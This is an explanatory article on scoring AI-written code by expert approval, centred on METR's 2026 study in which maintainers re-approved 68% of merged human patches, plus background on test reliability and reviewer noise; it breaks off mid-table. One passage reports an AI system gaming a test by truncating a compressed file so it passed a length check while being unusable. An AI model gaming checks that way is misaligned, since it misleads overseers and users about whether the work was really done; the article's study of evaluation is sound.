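# When experts reject work they once approved, and how AI scores should allow for it

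## Expert approval as a way to score AI work

Expert approval is one way to score the work of AI systems. An evaluator shows each piece of work to experts in the field, and the raw score is the share of pieces they would accept. Evaluators use this method for work that has no single right answer a computer could look up, such as a report, a design or a change to a large program.

Such a score is hard to interpret when the experts also reject good human work. In 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked people who run software projects to judge code changes by AI systems, mixed with human-written changes that the same projects had accepted earlier. The reviewers approved only 68% of the human changes. METR gives the example of an AI system whose work they approve 34% of the time. One could report its score as 34%, the share of its work that the reviewers approve, or as 50%, because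 that share is half the rate for the human changes. The right figure could also be something else, if the reviewers make mistakes that neither number allows for.

### How a code change gets into a project

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which also records every past change. In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose an improvement. The contributor works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. Reviewers can then discuss the proposal line by line while automated checks run on it, according to *About pull requests*, a help page from GitHub, which hosts many of these projects. The contributor answers and revises, and someone merges the change once reviewers have approved it and the required checks have passed.

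Maintainers decide whether to accept a contribution. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?* describes them as the contributors who set a project's direction and manage its organisation. A maintainer may accept a pull request, turn it down, ask for changes or leave it unanswered, and this choice is called the merge decision. It matters more to the maintainers than to the contributor because maintainers have to deal with the code for longer.

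In everyday work, a request for changes usually leads to another round of revision and review. An evaluation that allows only one decision per pull request has to count that request as a rejection, so "rejected" can describe anything from a useless change to one that needs ten more minutes of work.

### What automated tests miss

Most coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, use an automated grader instead of maintainers. The grader is a program that runs tests on the submitted code. Each test is small. For example, one in METR's *Research Update* (2025) checks a function that extracts part of a text. It gives the function "hello", asks for the first three characters, and passes if the function returns "hel".

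METR's 2026 work uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug fixes from twelve software projects written in Python. Each task pairs a problem report (an "issue") with the pull request that solved it. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the AI system gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The evaluators withhold the golden patch, which is the human-written change the project merged, and two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, which checks that the fix has not broken something else. The AI system solves the task only if every test passes.

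Tests like these are quick, reusable and need no human reader. But Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TestJack* that they check only the behaviour their writers anticipated. In one example, an AI system had to produce a compressed file smaller than another, and the tests compared only the lengths. The system cut the data off one byte short of the other file's length and passed with a file that no program could decompress. In another example, which looks like an honest oversight, the task was to let users assign new values to selected positions in a list. The submitted code went wrong when the new values came from that same list, but the tests had used only separate lists.

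Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. A programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, in part because of such tests, and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding faults in SWE-bench Pro too. The problem arises partly because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, rarely with other possible solutions in mind.

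Some qualities are hard to test. METR pointed out in 2025 that clear documentation is hard to write a test for, so its researchers read a set of AI-written changes themselves and asked whether a project could merge each one without substantial extra work. They looked for missing or incorrect core functions, thin testing, poor documentation, formatting faults, and code too verbose or brittle to maintain. The usual tests cover little beyond the core functions, but an expert can weigh all of these and judge whether the work is useful to the project. OpenAI calls grading by trained reviewers resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

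### Reliability and validity

The same code run through the same tests will nearly always get the same result, but two experts may disagree about it, and one expert may later change their mind. Specialists in educational testing have long dealt with human markers, and they distinguish two properties of a score. Their common reference is the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes with two other professional bodies.

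Scores are reliable if repeating the procedure gives much the same results, and valid if they support the conclusions people draw from them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes reliability in AI evaluation as agreement under the same conditions, and construct validity as agreement with what the measure is meant to capture.

Suppose three teachers mark a pile of essays for the quality of the argument, and all three give higher marks for neat handwriting without noticing it. Their marks agree closely and would hardly change if they marked the pile again next month. The marks are reliable, but as a measure of argument they are consistently biased towards neat handwriting. Adding a fourth teacher with the same bias would only make the marks look more accurate.

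The marks would still be good evidence of something else, such as which essays these teachers like. This is why the Iowa Measurement Research Foundation (IMRF, 2022) objects to the phrase "valid test" and insists that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores. Similarly, suppose the maintainers of a software project reject every change that breaks their formatting rules. Their approval rate is then a fair guide to how much AI work the project would accept as it stands, but a poor guide to how often the AI system fixes the bug. Whether 34% is the "right" score depends partly on which of these one wants to know.

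*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists content validity among the things to check, meaning whether an evaluation covers everything it is supposed to measure or only a part that is easy to measure. Automated tests may cover only the easily measured part. Expert approval covers more, but it combines several qualities into a single yes or no, so a rejection without an explanation doesn't show which quality was lacking.

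### True and false approval rates

If a teacher gives numerical marks that are too high about as often as too low, the errors largely cancel in the average of many essays. Mistakes in approving or rejecting work don't cancel in this way. When every item in a batch is acceptable, a reviewer can only err by rejecting one, so every mistake lowers the score, whereas every mistake raises it when no item is acceptable. Wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals therefore need to be counted separately.

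Imagine a reviewer with 100 items, of which 50 are in fact acceptable and 50 are not:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptable work | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unacceptable work | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| All work | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The true approval rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the chance that a reviewer approves work that is in fact acceptable. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false approval rate, which equals one minus specificity, is the chance that a reviewer approves work that is in fact unacceptable. Here it is 5 out of 50, or 10%.

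This reviewer's raw score for the batch is 45%, a little under the 50% that is really acceptable. Now give the same reviewer a weaker batch with 20 acceptable items and 80 unacceptable ones. At the same two rates the reviewer approves 16 of the acceptable items and 8 of the others, which makes a raw score of 24%, a little over the truth. The reviewer has not become more lenient. There was simply more bad work to approve by mistake. In general, if *p* is the share of acceptable work,

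raw score = *p* × true approval rate + (1 − *p*) × false approval rate.

So a raw score of 34% is consistent with different shares of acceptable work. If reviewers approve 68% of acceptable work and no unacceptable work, half the work is acceptable. If they also approve 20% of unacceptable work, only about 29% is acceptable with the same score.

All this assumes that somebody knows which items are acceptable. Finding out requires a standard other than the reviewer's own decision, perhaps a much longer investigation or a record of how the code behaved in use. The choice of standard is easy to overlook. When METR examines the automated grader, it calls it a false negative when the grader fails a patch that a maintainer would merge. This treats the maintainer's decision as correct, which is reasonable for finding the grader's mistakes but cannot reveal mistakes by the maintainer.

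### Agreement between judges

Without an outside standard, researchers can still compare judges with one another. Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the work judged and not from who judged it. Researchers often express it as an intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form as a ratio of variances, variance being the usual statistical measure of spread:

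ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance).

Suppose reviewers score a set of papers out of ten. Real differences in quality between the papers contribute a variance of 3, and disagreement among the reviewers contributes 1. The ICC is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. If the reviewers' disagreement also contributed 3, the ICC would be 0.5. Liljequist and colleagues consider reliability evidently poor at about 0.5 or below. Researchers often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, though the value needed depends on the use.

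The ICC depends on the papers as well as the reviewers. If the same reviewers were equally careful but scored papers that differed less, with a variance of only 1, the ICC would drop to 0.5. IMRF therefore treats reliability as a property of a particular set of scores.

If one reviewer gives every paper one point less than a colleague, the two rank the papers identically. The consistency version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ignores this gap, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as unwanted variance. The gap can matter a great deal for approval decisions. If the pass mark is six, the harsher reviewer rejects every paper that the colleague passes with a six. When reviewers only approve or reject, researchers often report the percentage of decisions on which the reviewers agree, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects that percentage for agreement by chance.

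No version of the ICC can detect a mistake that all the judges share. The three teachers would have an ICC close to 1, because the score differences caused by their shared taste for neat handwriting are counted in the numerator as real differences between the essays.

It also matters who gives the second judgment. When one person judges the same item twice, any difference is occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments at different times, which mood and attention may affect. A reviewer who recognises the item may repeat the earlier verdict, which hides some of this noise. When two people judge once each, their disagreement includes occasion noise from both of them, plus lasting differences in taste and strictness. Panels pool several opinions, so individual quirks partly cancel, but two panels can still reach different verdicts because of who was chosen and how the discussion went.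 A maintainer might repeat every one of their own decisions and still disagree with a colleague on a third of them, so a disagreement rate measured in one of these set-ups cannot be used for another.

Agreement among judges also doesn't show how consistently the AI system performs. IMRF warns against confusing the consistency of the scorers with the consistency of the scores. The system may write a different patch when it tries the same task again, so the result can change even if the reviewers judge consistently.

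A maintainer who rejects a golden patch contradicts an earlier decision to accept it. That decision may have come from a colleague, a group after several rounds of revision, or even the same maintainer. The 68% figure raises two questions. The first is whether a rejection reflects a mistake now, a mistake then, or a change in what the maintainers want. The second is whether an evaluator should report the figure beside the AI system's raw score, divide the score by it, as METR does, or correct the score in some other way.

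## The 2026 study that sent merged code back to maintainers

METR published the study behind the 68% figure on 10 March 2026. The researchers were Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. To test whether an AI system that solves 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified could also resolve 60% of the problems that users report to real projects, they gave maintainers AI-written patches that had already passed the benchmark's tests.

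### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a tool for running tests). METR paid them by the hour, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews high quality. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 95 come from these three projects. The AI models passed the automated tests about as often on these 95 tasks as on all 500, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

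The AI-written patches came from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI, using five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The study's researchers removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the bug.

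The maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, only for a side check. In the main results, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. A model's raw score is therefore the share of tasks on which its patch passed both the tests and the review.

The researchers mixed 47 golden patches, a random half of those for the 95 tasks, in with the AI patches. The maintainers knew that some of the pull requests came from humans, but they didn't know which ones, or that their own projects had already merged the human ones. They reviewed the patches in waves, and no wave contained the same problem twice. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided their project's patches at random.

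The maintainer reviewing each pull request either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection. The maintainer also estimated how far the patch had come toward being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, and reported how long the review took, how long it would take to write the change from scratch, and how confident they were in the decision.

### What happened to the golden patches

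The maintainers accepted about 68% of the golden patches, or 32 of the 47. Their progress ratings were much higher, averaging about 90%, and about 85% of the golden patches received a rating of 80% or more.

METR concludes from this contrast that the "last mile" before acceptance is partly a matter of subjective judgment. On this reading, a maintainer who rejects a golden patch usually agrees that it does most of the job but wants something more before merging it. One reviewer might accept a slightly awkward function and tidy it up later, while another might ask the contributor to rewrite it first.

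The ratings fit this explanation for about half of the rejections. The maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 golden patches, and about seven of the 47 were rated below 80%. If all seven were among the rejected patches, the other eight rejections were near misses, and the reviewer saw larger faults in the seven. But the rejected patches can't have been very bad on the whole. The average rating across all 47 was 90%, so even if every accepted patch was rated 100%, the rejected ones averaged about 69%.

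METR treated the 68% as a measure of noise in the maintainers' decisions and divided the AI models' scores by it. The automated scores needed no such adjustment, because every golden patch passes the benchmark's tests.

### The gap between tests and maintainers

The automated scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores before the division and 24.2 points higher after it. The standard errors are 2.2 and 2.7 points, so chance in which patches were sampled cannot explain either gap, though these errors don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure.

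The approximate averages follow from the two gaps. The five models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks. Their raw score from the maintainers was about 23%, or 33% after dividing by 0.68. So the maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the golden patches. METR's headline is that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment, but by these averages the share is a little over 40%.

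The researchers also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it at least about 80% of the way to a mergeable change. This reduced the raw gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the gap came from patches that maintainers rejected but considered nearly ready, and the rest came from patches that needed more work. The automated scores also rose faster from older to newer models than the maintainers' approval rates did, but METR regards that as weak evidence.

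The reasons for rejection also show that more than taste was involved. The form offered three:

- **Code quality:** the patch is too verbose, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** the patch damages another part of the program.
- **Core functionality:** the patch has bugs or doesn't solve the reported problem.

Some patches passed every test and still failed for the last reason. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more core faults among its test-passing patches. Maintainers accepted few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many outright test failures gave way to patches whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic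 models.

After normalization, the gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer judged all the pytest patches and another judged all the Sphinx patches, so pytest's larger gap could come from either a strict reviewer or unusually high standards across the project.

The order of the reviews could also have biased the results. A maintainer could see the same problem several times, each time with a different solution, and might become harsher after seeing a good one. METR checked whether acceptance changed from wave to wave, after controlling for the model and the problem. The chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7 points. This is not evidence of an ordering effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one in either direction.

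### Good patches that fail the tests

METR counted every test failure as a rejection, which assumes that the benchmark never fails a patch that a maintainer would merge. To check this, maintainers reviewed the 31 test-failing patches, which covered 27 problems, and found a wrongly failed patch for only one problem (3.7%). The researchers took these patches from a pilot and a later check rather than picking them at random. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

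OpenAI had reported a much higher rate of faulty tests two weeks earlier, when it explained why it would no longer report scores on this benchmark. Some tasks in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, were impossible to solve as described. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the new version became a standard part of AI model announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

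OpenAI staff selected 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a pull request that had fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function. The AI system received a description of only one bug but had to pass tests for all three.

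OpenAI's 59.4% doesn't contradict METR's 1 in 27. OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about one in six of the whole benchmark if the other tasks are sound. METR's check was too small to rule out a rate of that size.

The effect on the maintainers' scores would be limited. The models' patches failed the tests on about 42% of tasks. If the maintainers would have merged one in 27 of those patches, the average raw score would rise by less than two points. If they would have merged one in six, it would rise by seven points, and the normalized gap would shrink from 24 points to about 14. Even that substantial correction would leave the models with lower scores from maintainers than from tests.

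OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the test material. The tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes AI companies use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. A task for the web framework Django required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't mention, but GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that such a parameter existed. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and urged other developers to stop reporting them too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

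Contamination probably can't explain the gap that METR found. A model that had memorized a golden patch would pass the tests, and the maintainers would probably accept its code too, so both scores would be too high.

### How the review differed from everyday work

The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, so nobody would have to use or maintain the code they accepted. The problems were also old, and the maintainers had to judge each solution against the code as it stood at the time.

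The maintainers also lacked the usual automated checks, because the researchers could not keep those checks working on old versions of the code. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to do their best without the checks.

Projects often expect contributors to add tests along with a fix. METR asked the maintainers to ignore this requirement because nobody had instructed the AI systems to write proper tests, and it describes the decision as generous to the AI patches.

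Reviewers may have been able to tell where some patches came from, even though the source was hidden. Each golden patch was already part of a project the reviewer knew well, so the reviewer might have recognized it. AI-written code also has stylistic patterns that can reveal its source. A reviewer who recognized a golden patch would probably be inclined to approve it. If so, a perfectly blind review would have produced a re-approval rate below 68%, and dividing by that lower rate would have given the AI models higher normalized scores.

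The most important difference is that the AI systems had no chance to revise their first attempts, while a golden patch is the human-written version that a project merged after any rounds of review. For this reason, METR says its figures don't compare AI with humans under equal conditions.

The researchers claim that people who read a benchmark score as the share of real problems an AI system can resolve may overestimate how useful the system is without further guidance or feedback. They do not claim that benchmarks are useless or unfit for comparing models. They also do not claim that the models were incapable of passing a maintainer's review, since better instructions might have solved many of the problems with code quality and project standards. They suggest that a future study could compare how long AI systems and people take to reach a finished patch, including all rounds of revision.

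### The smaller study of August 2025

METR had tried a similar comparison in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. It passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers examined one pull request for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 pull requests had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and only one had a fault in its core function. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make these four mergeable, while the original contributors had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. The estimate for all 15 was 42 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough, but they suggest that an unmergeable patch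 can still save a good deal of work.

The two studies differ in several ways:

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | METR's researchers | Four project maintainers |
| AI models | 1 | 5 |
| Tasks | 18, of which 15 reviewed | 95 |
| Average size of the human change | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Patch must include good tests | Yes | No |
| Human-written patches reviewed | None | 47 |

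The fall from 15 rejections out of 15 in the first study to about 60% in the second doesn't show that AI systems improved, because the first study's tasks were much larger and its standard was stricter. The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the rejections, because in 2025 nobody knew whether reviewers with the same checklist would also have rejected code that the projects had merged. The golden patches in the later study made it possible to check.

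### Newer models and later studies

All five models in the March study are now old. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and The Decoder noted when the study appeared that programmers had already switched to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also reported that Becker, one of the researchers, thought AI abilities were doubling every three to six months, so even a large shortfall would soon disappear. Several more generations of models have been released since. The 24-point gap was measured on systems from 2024 and 2025, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for current ones.

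Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) recalls that early AI fixes hid symptoms without addressing the cause, and says that over the past year most have landed "in the right ballpark". This is one person's experience, but it concerns newer systems and real contributions.

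In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes that slowdown a little less surprising. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 it considered the data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to join a study that would make them do some of their work without AI (METR, 2026).

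None of the later studies described here had maintainers review new AI patches and golden patches side by side, as the March study did. The closest is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, along with the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Tests and language models then apply these conditions, so no maintainer reads the AI system's patch. A patch that fails an essential condition scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score for quality.

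In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) had introduced larger tasks and stricter conditions, under which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted scores, not estimates of how many patches a maintainer would merge. They suggest that newer models still fall well short of what maintainers ask for, at least on hard tasks and by the standards of Cognition, which has a product to sell. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels an earlier version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

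Cognition also found that merged code is not always a safe reference. Its checks often found rare cases that a merged solution handled badly, and once found a security vulnerability. In 80% of the new version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the accepted pull request.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) uses another substitute for live review. Across 303 tasks from 75 repositories, it has separate tests for the kinds of demands reviewers make beyond a working fix. Many of the AI repairs that passed the ordinary tests failed to meet at least one of these demands. This agrees with METR's main result, although the method covers only demands that someone can write a test for.

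Maintainers' decisions on real pull requests from AI systems are hard to interpret, even though they have real consequences. According to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a rejection may reflect a project's workflow rather than the quality of the code, and a pull request may have been merged because people corrected it. Reviewers often don't explain their decisions either. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examines AI changes meant to make programs faster, 61% of the rejections had no stated reason.

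Faults that a reviewer missed can show up after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged pull requests by AI systems and compares them with human ones from the same repositories. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI systems as for humans. At the time of the merge, the changes that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest, so reviewers had few signs to go on.

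## What a second rejection can mean

There are at least five possible reasons for rejecting a patch that a project has already merged, and each predicts different results from further checks. METR treated the 68% re-approval rate as a sign of one of them, noise in the maintainers' decisions.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The same person judges differently on another day | Reviewers who judge an item twice under the same conditions reverse some of their own decisions, in both directions |
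| The second reviewer is stricter or has other tastes | Each reviewer repeats their own decisions but differs from the other reviewer |
| Standards have changed | The same reviewers approve recently accepted work more often than work accepted long ago |
| The second reviewer lacks the discussion, tools or stakes of the first | Approvals rise when some reviewers, picked at random, get these back |
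| The first approval was a mistake or a lucky pass | Later evidence, such as a bug report or the verdict of a large panel, goes against the work |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a lenient maintainer may have merged a borderline patch years ago after a long discussion, and a stricter colleague may review it today while tired and without seeing that discussion.

In such results, the second reviewer is usually another person from the same institution, so the summary people often give, "experts reject work they previously approved", is imprecise. The four maintainers in METR's study judged patches that their projects had merged, whoever had made the original decision. Peters and Ceci's experiment, in which psychology journals rejected articles they had already published, tested the journals rather than individual referees. Neither result shows how often people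 would reverse their own decisions.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides unwanted variation in judgments into three kinds. In its example, two judges sentence the same ten defendants. If one judge gives longer sentences on average, the difference is level noise. If the judges rank the defendants differently, perhaps because one is harder on repeat offenders and the other on people who harmed a vulnerable victim, the difference is pattern noise, which can exist even when their averages are equal. The third kind, occasion noise, is the day-to-day variation in one judge's decisions.

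A reviewer who changes their mind on another day shows occasion noise. A stricter colleague adds level noise, and a colleague with different tastes adds pattern noise. Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is often the largest of the three, and they trace it to people's values and preferences.

Level and pattern noise can produce similar re-approval rates. Suppose one maintainer approves seven of ten patches, and a second approves five of those seven and none of the others. The second maintainer is stricter, and the re-approval rate is 71%. If the second maintainer instead approves seven patches, but only four are the same, the re-approval rate is 57%, although neither maintainer is stricter. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the maintainers' approval rates over the whole batch.

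Even very experienced experts can differ widely in how often they give a particular diagnosis. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists independently examined slides of the same 792 suspicious skin lesions. The share that each pathologist called invasive melanoma ranged from 18.8% to 28.9%. The pathologist with the highest share also diagnosed the fewest non-invasive melanomas, so at least part of the difference came from where they drew the line between the two diagnoses rather than from how strict they were overall.

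In grant review, level noise seems to matter much less. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). They found that adjusting every score for the reviewer's general leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer responded to a particular application. Some of that may be lasting taste and some may be the mood of the day, but researchers can't separate the two unless the same person reviews the same application again.

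### The same expert, twice

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues ran such a test in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012). Fingerprint examiners compare a mark of the kind left at a crime scene with a clean print from a known person. They decide whether the two came from the same finger or different fingers, or call the evidence inconclusive. The researchers knew the right answer for every pair. About seven months after an initial test, 72 examiners each judged 25 of the same pairs again, without being told they had seen them before.

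The examiners repeated about 89% of their "same finger" decisions and 90% of their "different finger" decisions. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive", and outright reversals were less common. The rates depended heavily on how difficult the examiners themselves had found the comparison:

| Decision and difficulty | Same examiner repeats it | Another examiner agrees |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same finger, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
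| Same finger, difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Different finger, easy or medium | 88% | 77% |
| Different finger, difficult | 70% | 50% |

Ulery and colleagues think much of the inconsistency comes from forcing a continuous range of evidence into a few categories. An examiner who sees slightly more or less detail in a borderline print the second time may put it in a different category.

The study also helps to separate occasion noise from slow changes in standards. Before comparing two prints, examiners decide whether the mark contains enough detail to identify anyone. Some examiners saw the same mark twice during the initial test, typically a week apart, and repeated 92.2% of these decisions. After seven months the figure was 89.7%. Most of the inconsistency therefore appeared within days, when examiners had had little time to change their standards and might have remembered the mark.

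Pathologists can be more consistent still, at least when the question is narrow and they have just had training. Doctors choose lung cancer treatments partly by the share of tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a programme in which pathologists scored the same 15 samples on two days, producing 4,441 pairs of readings. The two readings agreed on whether a sample was above a 1% cut-off in 95.9% of pairs, and on whether it was above a 50% cut-off in 91.4%.

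The second figure includes samples that a pathologist placed below the 50% line both times, whereas a re-approval rate counts only samples placed above the line the first time. The same counts give a re-approval rate of about 90%. But the readings were only a day apart, so some pathologists may have remembered their first answer.

Wine judges are much less consistent. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) studied 65 to 70 judges a year for four years. Each panel tasted 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group, and another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If reviewers of other work behave the same way, their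 rejections will be more stable than their approvals, and a test that repeats only approvals will understate their overall consistency.

These results suggest that occasion noise alone could explain METR's 68% only if most golden patches were difficult to judge. The fingerprint examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions overall, but only about 70% on the comparisons they called difficult. The parallel is rough, because a maintainer weighs many more qualities than an examiner looking at two prints. Still, differences between people, or between the two reviews, probably account for some of the rejections.

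### Changed standards

Software projects adopt new conventions, and maintainers learn from old mistakes, so a patch that was normal when merged may look careless a few years later. METR asked its maintainers to judge each patch against the code as it stood at the time, but habits acquired since then are hard to set aside.

*Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-examined skin lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that earlier pathologists had called atypical moles. The article treats this as evidence that the definition of melanoma has widened.

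It is good evidence, but the same result can have other causes. Atypical moles are borderline by nature. In another study that the article cites, pathologists agreed only 50% of the time on whether a lesion was a severely atypical mole or an early melanoma. Skin specialists were also more likely than general surgical pathologists to call such lesions melanoma, so it matters who did the second reading.

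Noise would change diagnoses in both directions, so some lesions once called melanomas would now be called moles. A general shift towards melanoma would rule out noise as the whole explanation, but it could still come from readers who are stricter than the original ones. To rule that out, the same readers would need to judge a mixture of old and recent cases. If standards have changed, they should agree with the recent diagnoses more often. In software, maintainers could be tested on whether they re-approve patches from last year more often than patches from five years ago.

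### Missing discussion, tools and stakes

The first reviewer of a pull request can ask the contributor why a line looks odd, but a second reviewer working alone on a copy has to judge it without an explanation. METR's maintainers also had no automated checks, and their decisions had no effect on the real projects.

The maintainers also had fewer options than in everyday work, where they can fix a small fault themselves and merge the change. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 364 merged pull requests by AI systems and found that a reviewer had added corrections before the merge in 28 of them (7.7%). METR's form did not offer that option, so the same small fault could lead to a rejection.

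Low stakes may also make people harsher. Harnad (1985) notes in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* that when new reviewers repeated the National Science Foundation's grant review, their ratings were about 7% lower than the originals. This may be because the new reviewers knew their ratings would not decide anything, though time had also passed between the two reviews. Harnad also suggests that reviewers generally lean towards criticism because they want to improve the work and prove themselves. METR's bonus for highly rated reviews was a sensible way to encourage careful work, but it might also have encouraged the maintainers to find something to criticise.

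Researchers can measure these effects by varying the review conditions. For example, they could randomly assign reviewers to see either the code alone or the code with the original discussion and automated check results. If reviewers with the added context approve clearly more golden patches, missing context explains part of the 68%.

### Lucky passes and regression to the mean

Sometimes the first reviewer was wrong to approve the work, as when Cognition found a security vulnerability in a merged solution. But a second rejection can also result from how the work was selected, even if nobody's standards have changed and neither decision is clearly wrong.

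Suppose ten patches each deserve 6 out of 10, which is also the pass mark. The reviewer scores each patch one point too high or one point too low, with equal chance. On average, five patches get a 7 and pass, and the other five get a 5 and fail. The project merges the five that passed, and the same reviewer later scores them again. Each again has an equal chance of a 7 or a 5, so on average their score falls from 7 to 6, and two or three of the five fail.

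Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people pick items for their high scores, they pick partly for quality and partly for luck, and only the quality carries over to the next measurement. The same effect would raise the average score of the five rejected patches from 5 to 6, and two or three of them would pass.

Most real batches also contain clearly good and clearly bad work. If *p* is an item's chance of approval at any one review, and the two reviews are independent, then on average

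re-approval rate = (sum of *p*² over all items) / (sum of *p* over all items).

The denominator is the number of items one expects to pass the first review, and the numerator is the number one expects to pass both. Here is the result for a batch of 30:

| Items | Chance of approval | Pass first review | Pass both | Pass, then fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 strong | 95% | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 borderline | 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
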